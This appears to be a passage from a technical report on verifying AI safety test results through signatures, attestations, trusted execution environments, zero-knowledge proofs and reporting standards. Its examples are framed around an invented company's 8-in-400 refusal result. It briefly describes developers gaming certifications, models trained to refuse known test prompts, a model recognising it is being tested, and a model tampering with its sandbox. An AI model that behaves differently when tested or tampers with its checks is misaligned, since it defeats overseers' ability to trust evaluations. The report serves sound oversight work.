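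Six programs make a narrow sample, and people may be more careful than assistants. Still, Shan sensibly concludes that the software running the assistant should do the checking. Readers probably wouldn't check the signature on a system card either if they had to do it by hand. The website hosting the card could check the signature automatically and warn them if the check failed.

### Signed models and AI bills of materials

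A developer can sign a model in much the same way as a package. A model usually comes as a set of files, so the signing software hashes each one, lists the hashes and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the weights can then detect a swapped or damaged file. The Open Source Security Foundation, which backs Sigstore, has published a specification and tools for signing models.

Customers of a model like Claude Fable 5.2 send requests to the company's servers and never receive the weights. They have no file to hash, so a signature on the weights can't show them which model answered.

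Hashes also track a model's behaviour poorly. Storing the weights at a lower precision changes their hash, though the model may behave almost exactly as before. Turning off a filter or rewriting the system prompt can change the model's behaviour without changing the hash of the weights, so a signed safety result needs to cover the filters and settings as well.

A software bill of materials lists a product's components, which are mostly other people's packages. An AI bill of materials can also include datasets and other models, and the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for them. The invented company's list might include the judge model. If the company replaced the judge between two tests, the refusal rate could change even if the model under test had not. But the signature would still be valid if the company left a dataset off the list.

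### A sample attestation for the 8 in 400

The invented company could publish its result as an in-toto statement like this one:

| Part | Entry | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hashes of the weights, filters and settings | Whether the company released the system it tested |
| Predicate type | Safety evaluation result | Which fields the record should contain |
| Test set | Hash of the 400 requests | Whether a list disclosed later is the same one |
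| Test code | Hashes of the script, marking rule and judge model | Whether a later test used the same marking |
| Answer log | Hash of the 400 answers and verdicts | Whether anyone changed the log after signing |
| Result | 8 compliances in 400; no requests timed out | Whether the system card gives the same figures |
| Time | Start and end of the run, and time of the log entry | Whether the company had registered its plan by then |
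| Signer | The company's test pipeline | Who is vouching for the result |

The maintainers of in-toto vet predicate types for common uses. If developers agreed on one for safety evaluations, software could compare their records automatically.

Outside bodies could use the same format. A team that reran the 400 requests and counted 18 compliances would sign a statement with the same hashes for the system, test set and code, but its own log and result. If the team had written new requests, the different test set hash would show that its work wasn't an exact rerun. A statement about METR's test of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 would have a different subject hash from one about the released model. A website could therefore derive much of a claim's label from the signers and hashes, without relying on the developer's description of the testing.

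The attestation gives good evidence that nobody altered the record after signing, and it identifies the system to anyone who can hash the weights. But the signatures and hashes would still be valid if the company had altered the count before signing, mishandled timed-out requests or left out the role-play run. Establishing that the company ran the test as stated takes other cryptographic methods or an outside witness.

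### Why a rerun doesn't give matching hashes

Two people who build refusal-marker correctly from the same inputs can get identical files, but they will probably get different answers if they send the same 400 requests to the same model.

One reason is that language models usually pick each word, or part of a word, at random from a set of likely ones. Developers can turn this off, but rounding can still cause differences. A computer using standard arithmetic calculates (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. A model adds up a huge number of values, and the order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that may change the rest of the answer. If the judge is also a language model, it can vary in the same ways.

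If each of the 400 answers has a 99% chance of being identical in a rerun, the chance that all of them are identical is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%, and a single changed word gives the log a completely different hash. If the true compliance rate is 2% and the runs are independent, two honestly reported runs will produce the same number of compliant answers only about one time in ten. A mismatch between two test logs is therefore normal, unlike a mismatch in a reproducible build, which is a reason to investigate.

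A laboratory with the weights can often make a rerun of a test match the original by fixing the random choices, chips, software and number of requests processed together. This helps check that the company ran the test, but it can hide how the model behaves in ordinary use. Suppose the model complies with a certain request one time in 20. With everything fixed, it will either comply every time or refuse every time, so a hundred reruns could all end in refusal.

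Solarin and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. They counted two packages as a match if their files were identical, if only the packaging details differed, or if the only differences in the code were in parts that don't run, such as documentation. They didn't count different code that behaves the same way, because automated analysis can't reliably establish that it does.

Safety tests could have a similar scale. Two runs might produce identical answers, the same verdict on every request, counts within an agreed margin, or only the same conclusion about the 5% limit. For most models, an outside team can realistically hope for one of the last two. The team's attestation should state which one it found and give the margin.

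## Cryptographically anchored test results

A signature can't show whether an employee of the invented company made up some of the 400 answers before signing the log. To rule that out, an outsider needs evidence that connects the published 2% to the model. The company can provide some evidence with little effort by committing to its records and letting someone open a random sample. It can provide more by running the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that can sign a report of the code loaded in it. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, removes the need to trust the hardware but takes far more computing than the test itself.

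### Commitments and random spot checks

Before the test, the company publishes commitments to the model and its filters, the 400 requests and the test plan, to fix everything it might later want to change. After the run, it publishes a commitment to the log of answers and verdicts.

A plain hash does not always hide its input. If the company hashed only the number 8, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 400 and see which one matched. The company therefore adds a long random number to the data before hashing it, and keeps that number secret until it opens the commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) requires a commitment to be hiding, meaning it leaks nothing about its contents, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly open it as something else.

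The company commits to each of the 400 records separately so that it can open them individually. It combines the commitments in pairs, round by round, into a single hash, as a transparency log does, and publishes that hash. To open a record later, the company reveals the record, its random number and nine other hashes, one for each round of pairing.

An outside checker can pick records at random, receive them in confidence and confirm that they match the published hash. The checker also regrades each answer.

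Suppose that 10 of the 400 records are false, that the checker opens 60, and that the checker would recognise a false record on seeing it. The first false record escapes if it is among the 340 that stay closed, which has a probability of 340/400. If it does, 339 of the remaining 399 records are closed, so the second escapes with a probability of 339/399, and so on. The chance that all ten escape is

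340/400 × 339/399 × … × 331/391 ≈ 0.193,

so the checker finds at least one about 81% of the time. Opening 103 records would raise this to 95%.

The number of false records needed to turn a failure into a pass depends on the company's limit. A 5% limit allows 20 compliances in 400 records. If the company reported 8 but the model complied at least 21 times, at least 13 records must be false, and opening 60 would expose at least one of them about 88% of the time. If the company reported 20, a single false record could have changed the outcome, and the checker would have only a 15% chance of finding it. The checker therefore needs to open many more records when the reported result is close to the limit.

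The company must not know in advance which records the checker will open. If the sample were calculated from the published hash, the company could change one of its random numbers before publishing, get a new hash and a new sample, and repeat this until the sample missed all ten false records. With a 19% chance each time, it would need about five tries. Using a public lottery draw held after the company publishes its hash to choose the sample would prevent this.

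Spot checks work well against wrong verdicts, because the checker can read the answer and disagree with the verdict, but invented answers are harder to catch. The checker can send the same request to the model again, but honest runs also produce different answers, and the company could connect the checker to another model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting hosted by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes work on recomputing a model's outputs closely enough to expose such substitutions. One researcher there presented a prototype that handles the small calculation differences between runs.

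### How a TEE vouches for a test

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to run a test on a machine that the company can't interfere with, which would leave the checker less to guess about. Its hardware encrypts the memory it uses with keys that the server's operator cannot read. When it starts, it hashes the software it loads to produce a value called a measurement. The chip signs the measurement with a key derived from a secret built in at the factory, and the manufacturer certifies that key. Anyone who receives the signed report can compare the measurement with that of software they have already inspected.

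An attestation report identifies the software but doesn't show how it behaves. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of a program that sends all its data to another server, which would destroy confidentiality without breaking the hardware's encryption. Somebody has to read the code and confirm that it produces the measurement in the report. Reproducible builds make that confirmation possible.

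### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run a safety test in a TEE when the developer won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its test. For the invented company and an outside auditor, it would work like this:

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the company first loads it into one that compresses it by storing the weights at lower precision. The TEE signs a statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one.
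2. For the audit, a fresh TEE starts from public software, creates a pair of keys and signs a report containing its measurement and public key.
3. The company and the auditor each check this report. The company then encrypts its weights so that only this TEE can read them, and the auditor does the same with the 400 requests and the test code.
4. The TEE runs the test code in a sandbox, a walled-off area that keeps faulty or malicious code away from the rest of the system. It releases a single total, such as 8 in 400, with a signed statement that ties the total to the hashes of the model, code and requests. The statement goes into a transparency log.
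5. Customers later use the model through another TEE, which loads the weights only if their hash matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its result.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These TEEs had no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs language models. Schnabl and colleagues sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summarising and toxic conversation, and compared the TEE with ordinary machines. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

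| | TEE | Same number of processor cores, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the cost of the TEE at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The second figure looks too low. By the prices in the table, the TEE cost nearly 50 times as much as the GPU, and the ordinary processor without a TEE cost roughly 21.7 times as much as the GPU.

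Running the test in a TEE can be affordable even at 50 times the GPU's cost. If the 400 answers averaged 300 tokens, or 120,000 in total, the TEE would need about 18 hours and $7 to produce them, compared with 10 minutes and 14 cents on the GPU. A company about to release a model could easily spend that much time and money. Memory was the bigger obstacle, because these TEEs had so little that the researchers had to compress an already small model.

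Compression may also change how the model behaves. The signed statement from step 1 proves only that the compressed model was made from the original. In the prototype, the compressed model's accuracy on MMLU was 7.5 percentage points lower than the original's, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could process at once.

Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the TEE, in this case Amazon. The parties could run the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that a reader who trusts any one of them could rely on the result from that maker's hardware. But the weights and the test could also leak from each additional machine, so this would improve integrity but weaken confidentiality.

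Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) had already applied TEEs to model cards in *LAMINATOR*. In their system, a TEE measures a model's accuracy, fairness or robustness and signs the result for the card. Facts that no calculation can establish, such as where the training data came from, still need a certificate from a person or organisation that readers trust.

### TEEs with graphics processors

Newer TEEs include GPUs, which removes most of the speed penalty. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured two open models on an H100 GPU. With the protections on, the GPU produced 17.7% fewer tokens per second for one model and 21.1% fewer for the other.

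How much a TEE slows a model depends on what the evaluator does. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight H200 chips. Pour Demain, the think tank where Tlaie works on deeper outside access to models, supplied the tests. The protections slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% when evaluators used tools that record the model's internal states. The GPU itself runs at almost full speed in a TEE. The delay arises on the encrypted connection between the GPU and the main processor, and the recording tools made the two communicate much more often. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the TEEs, but the 33.4% slowdown is an unfavorable result for its product.

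Several GPUs can now work together under one set of protections. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the hardware also encrypts the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But the AViD report says that current systems are typically unsuitable for running models whose weights take up several terabytes.

### The Google DeepMind pilot

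On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier model. The aim is to keep an outside organization's prompts out of the training data. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to keeping exam questions from a student.

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK institute AISI and Anthropic did a trial run of a similar set-up, which OpenMined describes in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an open model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and the test had five questions, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

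Two outside bodies separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which fitted on a single H100 chip, in a double-blind evaluation. The roles below come from the technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

| Organisation | What it contributed | What the design kept from it |
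|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The weights and the code that runs the model | The prompts and the model's answers |
| AVERI | Evaluation of the answers to prompts from MLCommons, a benchmark organisation | The weights |
| Singapore's AI safety institute | Its own prompts, meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore | The weights |
| Google Cloud | The TEE, and the service that signed and verified its reports | Everything inside the TEE |
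| OpenMined | PySyft, the software for exchanging and approving code | The weights and prompts |

The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

Each side first asked the TEE for a signed report of its software, then uploaded its secrets in encrypted form. The TEE ran only code that both sides had approved. Whoever started the TEE could switch it off but had no other special power over it.

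Approving the code is hard because it can contain secrets too. Google's code could copy the prompts if it could send data out, but Google didn't want to show AVERI all of its code. Trask and colleagues proposed letting each side black out parts of its code, while software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the TEE.

The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Gemini relies on Google's own functions, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code wasn't open to inspection or limited to the list. Trask and colleagues write that AVERI knowingly accepted this. They disclose two other gaps. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the TEE's operating system and get the same hash, because the build uses private signing keys, and Google's own services signed and checked the TEE's reports.

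These gaps matter more because Google, which was not supposed to see the prompts, owned both the model and the cloud provider that ran the test. The design assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together to defeat it, which is safer to assume when the provider has no interest in the test. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, but a pilot that used a neutral cloud company would have given AVERI better evidence that Google couldn't.

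The technical report gives no scores. It shows that two organisations ran a test without handing over their secrets, but not how often Gemini gave a harmful answer. AVERI's staff also decrypted the answers and judged them themselves. If they had published a result like 8 harmful answers in 400, the TEE's report could have supported the claim that the model produced those answers, but the count of 8 would still have depended on AVERI's judgement.

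By the team's account, the main cost was people's time. Legal agreements and code review held the work up more than the computing did.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof so that readers don't have to trust a chip maker. The developer would publish the hash of its weights and prove, without revealing the weights, that a model with that hash gives certain answers to certain requests. A sound proof system makes it practically impossible to construct a valid proof of a false statement.

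South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how to do this for a whole benchmark in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. They first translated the model into arithmetic constraints, which are equations that all hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. Software used these constraints to generate a large key for making proofs and a small key for checking them. They then ran the model on the test items in the normal way and produced a proof for each answer, keeping the weights secret and making the test item public. Each proof included the hash of the weights, so a reader could check that the same model had answered every item.

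The developer can release every answer with its proof, which lets readers calculate any score they like and perhaps find a weakness the developer didn't mention. Or it can keep the answers private and add a further proof that covers only the total. The second option would suit the 400 harmful requests better, since some answers might be dangerous to publish. But the proof would then have to cover the marking too. If a language model judged the answers, the developer would have to prove the judge's calculations as well.

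The price was enormous, even for tiny models:

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| nanoGPT, a very small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) | 2.7 seconds |

Each token a language model produces requires a separate proof. Proving 400 one-token answers from nanoGPT would have taken almost 13 days on one machine, and proving 400 answers of 300 tokens each would have taken over ten years. The developer could make the proofs in parallel or after the test, but somebody would still have to pay for the computing.

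Proving has become much faster since, though it is hard to say by how much. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. Academic systems can now prove GPT-2's output at about three tokens a second. In May, the AViD report described real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

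In August the start-up Attestable announced that it had solved the problem. Three mathematicians founded the Israeli company in 2025, and it has raised $20 million, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. Its founders didn't write the similarly named *Attestable Audits*. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company's technical post reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, on a single H100. Checking a proof took less than a second. If 53 tokens per second includes the time to make the proofs, the company's 120,000 tokens would take about 38 minutes.

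According to noze, the technical post doesn't settle that, because it gives neither the total proving time nor the memory required. It also doesn't name the proof system or analyse its soundness, so outsiders can't assess the claimed level of security. A flaw in the proof system could allow valid-looking proofs of false results. Attestable labels the figures as alpha, or early, results. They apply to at most about 16,000 tokens at a time, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B can normally handle, and to a version of the model that does its main multiplications in whole numbers. As of 12 August, the company had released nothing that would let anyone else repeat the measurements.

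noze cites a preprint by Xie, Lu and others that reports 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one processor core. At that rate, the 120,000 tokens would take 208 days. As noze points out, the two results can't be used to measure progress because the hardware and models differ. The Attestable figures would be a great advance if they are confirmed, and the company could resolve most of the doubts by publishing its method and letting others time it.

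### A certified 99% that fell below 30%

These methods cover different parts of the claim of 8 in 400:

| Property | Commitments and spot checks | TEE | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Fixes a model, but can't show that it gave the answers | Shows which weights ran | Shows which weights ran |
| Integrity | From the moment of commitment | From the answer to the published total | From the answer to the published total |
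| Execution | Partly, in the opened records | Yes, if the hardware and software are sound | Yes, for the steps the proof covers |
| Completeness | No | No | No |
| Validity | No | No | No |

A signature from a trusted execution environment (TEE) shows only that the machine ran the code it was given, so a faulty script can still produce a signed but wrong total. The company can also run the test in ten TEEs, or try it privately on an ordinary machine first, and publish only the result it likes. A public test plan filed in advance is still the best defence against this selective reporting.

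Luck and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could obtain a cryptographic certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that scored below 30% on new examples of the same kind. The cryptography worked as intended, but the certificate covered only one fixed set of test data, which the developer had known in advance. Readers would naturally have taken it as evidence about the model in general. A standard statistical comparison of the training and test data did not reveal the trick. Of nine published certification schemes the researchers examined, six were at least partly vulnerable, although some of these were vulnerable only when they used public test data.

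The experiments tested accuracy, fairness and privacy, and no one has shown the same effect for a large model's refusal rate. It probably applies there too, since a company that knows the 400 requests can train its model to refuse them but still comply with others.

Luck and colleagues address this problem by testing on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The developer must commit to its model before seeing any of the test, and the auditor must draw fresh examples each time, because a test set is no longer safe to use once the developer has learned most of it. They prove that, under these conditions, a model that passes also has the certified property on new data from the same source, within a small and calculable error.

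The invented company should commit to its model, and an outside body should write the 400 requests and commit to those. The test should run only after both have committed, so that neither can adapt its part to the other's. The arrangement in the DeepMind pilot could also keep the requests secret afterwards, so that the outside body could reuse them. The certificate would still not cover attackers who write differently from the outside body.

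Physical attacks have undermined some TEEs, which is a particular concern when the company under test owns the machines. Even without an attack, outsiders have few ways to inspect the chips, and Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem with relying on them for AI governance.

### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

A proof that a model complied with 8 of 400 test requests is of little use to customers if a different model answers them. The company might have retrained the model, compressed it to save money or loaded the wrong version. Customers of a closed model have no weights to hash, so the answers have to include evidence of which model produced them.

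One solution is the last step of the Attestable Audits design, in which customers can check that the hash in the statement attached to an answer matches the one in the system card. Duddu and colleagues call such a statement an inference card. The company would have to serve the model from TEEs all the time, which would slow every request and not just a few hundred test prompts.

A TEE's hardware measures what a machine loads when it starts, but the server reads the model's weights from disk later (Tinfoil, 2026). The TEE's report could therefore be correct about the software without identifying the model. To prevent this, Tinfoil includes a hash of the weights in the measured start-up settings. The operating system then checks every 4-kilobyte block against that hash as it reads it, and doesn't load a block that fails to match. By Tinfoil's own measurements, this makes loading a model from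 a fast disk take about 80% longer but doesn't slow its answers afterwards. A hash taken at start-up can't reveal later changes unless other software keeps checking. This casts doubt on speculation by Trask and colleagues that a model tampering with its own sandbox would change the hash and make the TEE halt immediately.

South and colleagues suggest challenges instead of constant proof. The company answers customers at normal speed, and a customer or regulator can later demand a zero-knowledge proof that a given answer came from the tested model. If the company uses a different model for a fraction f of its answers, k random challenges will expose it with probability

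1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If the company falsified 10% of the answers (f = 10%), 20 challenges would catch it about 88% of the time. With f = 1%, 20 challenges would catch it only 18% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 300. The company must not be able to predict which answers it will have to prove. It also has to record the random choices used to generate each answer, or it may be unable to prove even a genuine answer.

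Methods that require less computation may be enough for some purposes. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* proposes two that build on techniques for keeping a customer's prompts private. They add only a few tokens of computation and are meant to expose a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Developers also have reason to want outputs linked to specific weights, since the link would reveal tampering by an insider. The AViD report notes that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a particular set of weights.

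To support a refusal rate, the signed statement has to cover the weights that produced an answer, along with the filters, the system prompt and any software that decides which model handles a request. Some of these may change every week, and after any change the system no longer matches the tested version, even if the change makes it safer.

The company could rerun the 400 requests after each change and publish a new statement, which would take little effort once the test is automated. It would then need to replace the requests regularly or keep them secret from the people who adjust the filters. Between an update and the next test, the card should show the old result with its date and the version it applies to.

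## What each tier would require of an AI developer

To self-report a result, a developer would mainly have to write down what it already knows about its test. A reproduction or a cryptographic anchor would also require outsiders, contracts or special hardware, and might delay the release.

### Self-reported results

If this label meant only that a developer had published a number, it would demand nothing. It would be more useful if the developer had to report the test in enough detail for other people to judge it. STREAM, a standard for reporting tests in model and system cards, is a good basis. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, but most of it suits a refusal test too. The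 invented company could adapt it like this:

| What to report | What the company might print |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether it is the released version and, if not, how the two probably differ |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on, and how hard testers tried to get round them |
| Test items | 400 requests, who wrote them, and a typical example with dangerous details blacked out |
| Marking | The judge model, its instructions, and how often it agreed with human graders |
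| Settings | Attempts per request, length limit, randomness and tools |
| Runs and uncertainty | Every run, including discarded ones; 2%, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 3.9% |
| Other conditions | 7.75% for the role-play version |
| Meaning of the score | The 5% limit, when the company set it, and what result would have changed its conclusion |
| Signatory | The executive who answers for the figures |

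The requirements for a signatory and for reporting discarded runs are additions to STREAM, which calls only for the number of runs behind the published statistics. The signatory could be one of the members of executive management whom companies must make responsible for systemic risk under the European Code of Practice (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*).

STREAM partly addresses completeness by requiring a developer either to give results for major, safety-relevant variations on the test or to state that it didn't try any. To hide the role-play run, the developer would have to publish a false statement, which is riskier than saying nothing.

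The number of attempts per request can decide whether the company passes. Suppose it sends each of the 400 requests five times, and 2% of the 2,000 answers comply. If the same 8 requests succeed every time, an attacker gains nothing by trying again. But if every request has an independent 2% chance on each attempt, 9.6% of the requests (1 − 0.98⁵) will succeed at least once, almost twice the limit. The card should give both the share of answers that complied and the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

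Repeated runs may also add less certainty than they seem to. If the 2,000 answers were independent, the interval around 2% would narrow to about 1.5 to 2.7%. But if the same 8 requests succeed in every run, the four extra runs add no information about requests the company didn't write, and the interval stays at 1.0 to 3.9%.

STREAM lets a developer leave out details that are too dangerous to publish if it shows them to an independent body and publishes that body's confirmation. A self-reported result may therefore appear with that body's name, so the label should make clear that the body saw the withheld details but did not rerun the test.

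McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not the quality of the test itself. A card can meet every criterion and describe a badly flawed test, as long as it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws.

### How published cards score

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the standard. Counting partly met criteria, the Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any one test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

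The developers could have improved a lot by copying each other. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met in part or in full by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

OpenAI's o3 report omitted a caveat about a virology test, which could have misled readers about a dangerous ability. OpenAI had models pick a single answer to each question, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. The test's designer, SecureBio, later used a harder format in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published that format after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but the report could have warned that the single-answer format might hide an improvement.

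Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of their time, and had to use judgement to score them. The scores are more than a year old, and the researchers have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

*Evaluation Cards*, a much larger survey from 2026, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the results, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the evaluation, usually the length limit or the randomness setting. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' records for these pairs contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them.

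Outsiders had rarely checked a developer's number. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance variation, and the organisations may have used different settings, so a gap doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

Developers also change their own methods between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, traces such changes on that programming test. Anthropic averaged 5 trials for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks. A model that solved 80% of those 477 could score anywhere from 76% to 81% on the full set, depending on the 23 missing tasks. The paper suggests that some changes happen innocently,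 when a few runs fail in the rush before a launch and nobody wants to delay the launch to repeat them.

### Reproduced results

The European Code requires rigorous tests to be reproducible, but a developer can show this without anyone having reproduced them, for example by giving the EU's AI Office its data, code and documentation. A label that says "reproduced" should require an actual rerun. To make one possible, the invented company would have to:

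- keep the tested version available, along with the judge model
- supply a second version with the safeguards off
- hand over the requests, test code and marking rule, and lift its usual limits on use
- give the outside team enough time
- agree on how both sides will protect dangerous or secret material
- fix the margin and the number of requests before the rerun
- let the team publish its result, whatever it is.

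Charnock and colleagues call the first of these stable access, meaning that outsiders can still use a model after a newer one replaces it. They also warn that limits on use can leave evaluators with too few answers to draw a firm conclusion. The company might also suspend an ordinary account that sent 400 harmful requests.

A rerun with the filters on tests whether the 2% holds, while a rerun on the version without safeguards shows the team how much of that result depends on filters that an attacker might get round. The Code already calls for evaluators to have access to versions with the fewest safety measures, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators also need to see inside a model, because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

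*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators need to protect their unpublished test items just as developers need to protect their models. In an exact rerun, the 400 requests belong to the company, which could let the team read the dangerous ones on its premises or through an account that expires automatically. If the team writes 400 new requests, the company shouldn't see them, because it could train its next model on them.

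The right to publish matters most when a rerun contradicts the developer's result. Suppose outside teams rerun 100 results and contradict 20 of them. If developers can block publication of those 20, readers will see only the 80 successes and overestimate how reliable developers' numbers are. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that evaluators commit in advance to releasing their results at launch.

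Under that proposal, developers would hand over a near-final version at least a week before release, whereas the Code's usual period is 20 business days. Either period is long enough for 400 requests, but outside teams may have to serve several developers at once. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in a single week. If each had booked the same team for the 20 business days before its release, the bookings would have overlapped almost entirely.

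A company can avoid the delay by releasing the model with a self-reported result and adding the outside result later. The outside team would then also test the version that customers use. But its result would come too late to affect the release decision, which is a serious drawback for tests of the worst dangers.

### Anchored results

For a cryptographically anchored result, the company would have to:

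1. Publish hashes of the weights, filters, settings, requests and marking code before the test.
2. Keep its signing keys away from the people who run the test, and have a way to replace a stolen key.
3. Run the test in a TEE, or produce a zero-knowledge proof of the result.
4. Enter the signed result in a public log.
5. Show that customers receive the version it tested.

A developer could complete all but the third and fifth steps now, with free software and a few days' work. Those steps would protect the record but not show that the model gave the recorded answers. The label should therefore also require the third step, and state separately whether the developer has done the fifth.

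Google DeepMind's pilot showed that running the test in a trusted execution environment takes more organisational work than computation. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time.

Linking the test to the deployed model is harder. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. Customers could have checked this only if Anthropic had served the model from TEEs. In the measurements described earlier, TEEs cut the speed of ordinary use by 6.7% to 21.1%, so a company would need roughly 7% to 27% more hardware to serve the same customers. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on serving its model, the extra hardware would cost $70 million to $270 million a year, far more than the test itself.

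### What the work would cost

Running the 400 requests costs only a few dollars in computing, even in a TEE. Grading the answers by hand costs more. If each answer takes three minutes, one run takes 20 hours to grade and five runs take 100.

| Tier | Staff time | Money | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | Days, if the company kept good records | Little beyond staff pay | Little or none |
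| Reproduced | About 20 hours of marking per run, plus contracts, security and a contact person | A few dollars for the model; the evaluator's fee is the uncertain part | None after release; one to four weeks before it |
| Anchored | Legal agreements and code review | Small for one test; 7–27% more hardware to serve the model from TEEs | Uncertain; probably longest the first time |

These are rough estimates for the invented company, and several entries rest on weak evidence. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to add little work to a rigorous test, but they did not time safety teams at work. When they wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences would satisfy many criteria. Charnock and colleagues describe the strain on developers' staff but do not quantify it. They suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and following a common standard so that the two sides spend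 less time negotiating.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the best available source of prices for outside work, puts an audit that includes sample reruns at $1 million or more. That price also covers interviews, document reviews and much else, so it is a poor guide to the cost of repeating one test.

### Which claims can reach which tier

The 8 in 400 comes from a fixed list of requests, which makes it one of the easier claims to check. Other evidence in a system card is harder to repeat:

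| Claim | Self-reported | Reproduced | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark score | Yes | Yes, with the same items and model version | Yes, for models that fit in available TEEs |
| Human red-team exercise | Yes | Successful attacks only | The record of attacks, but not the testers' skill |
| Biological-risk study with human participants | Yes | The grading; repeating the rest means a new study | The plan and records, but not how participants behaved |
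| Judgement that overall risk is low | Yes, as an argument | No, though outsiders can review it | Only the text and some of the supporting results |

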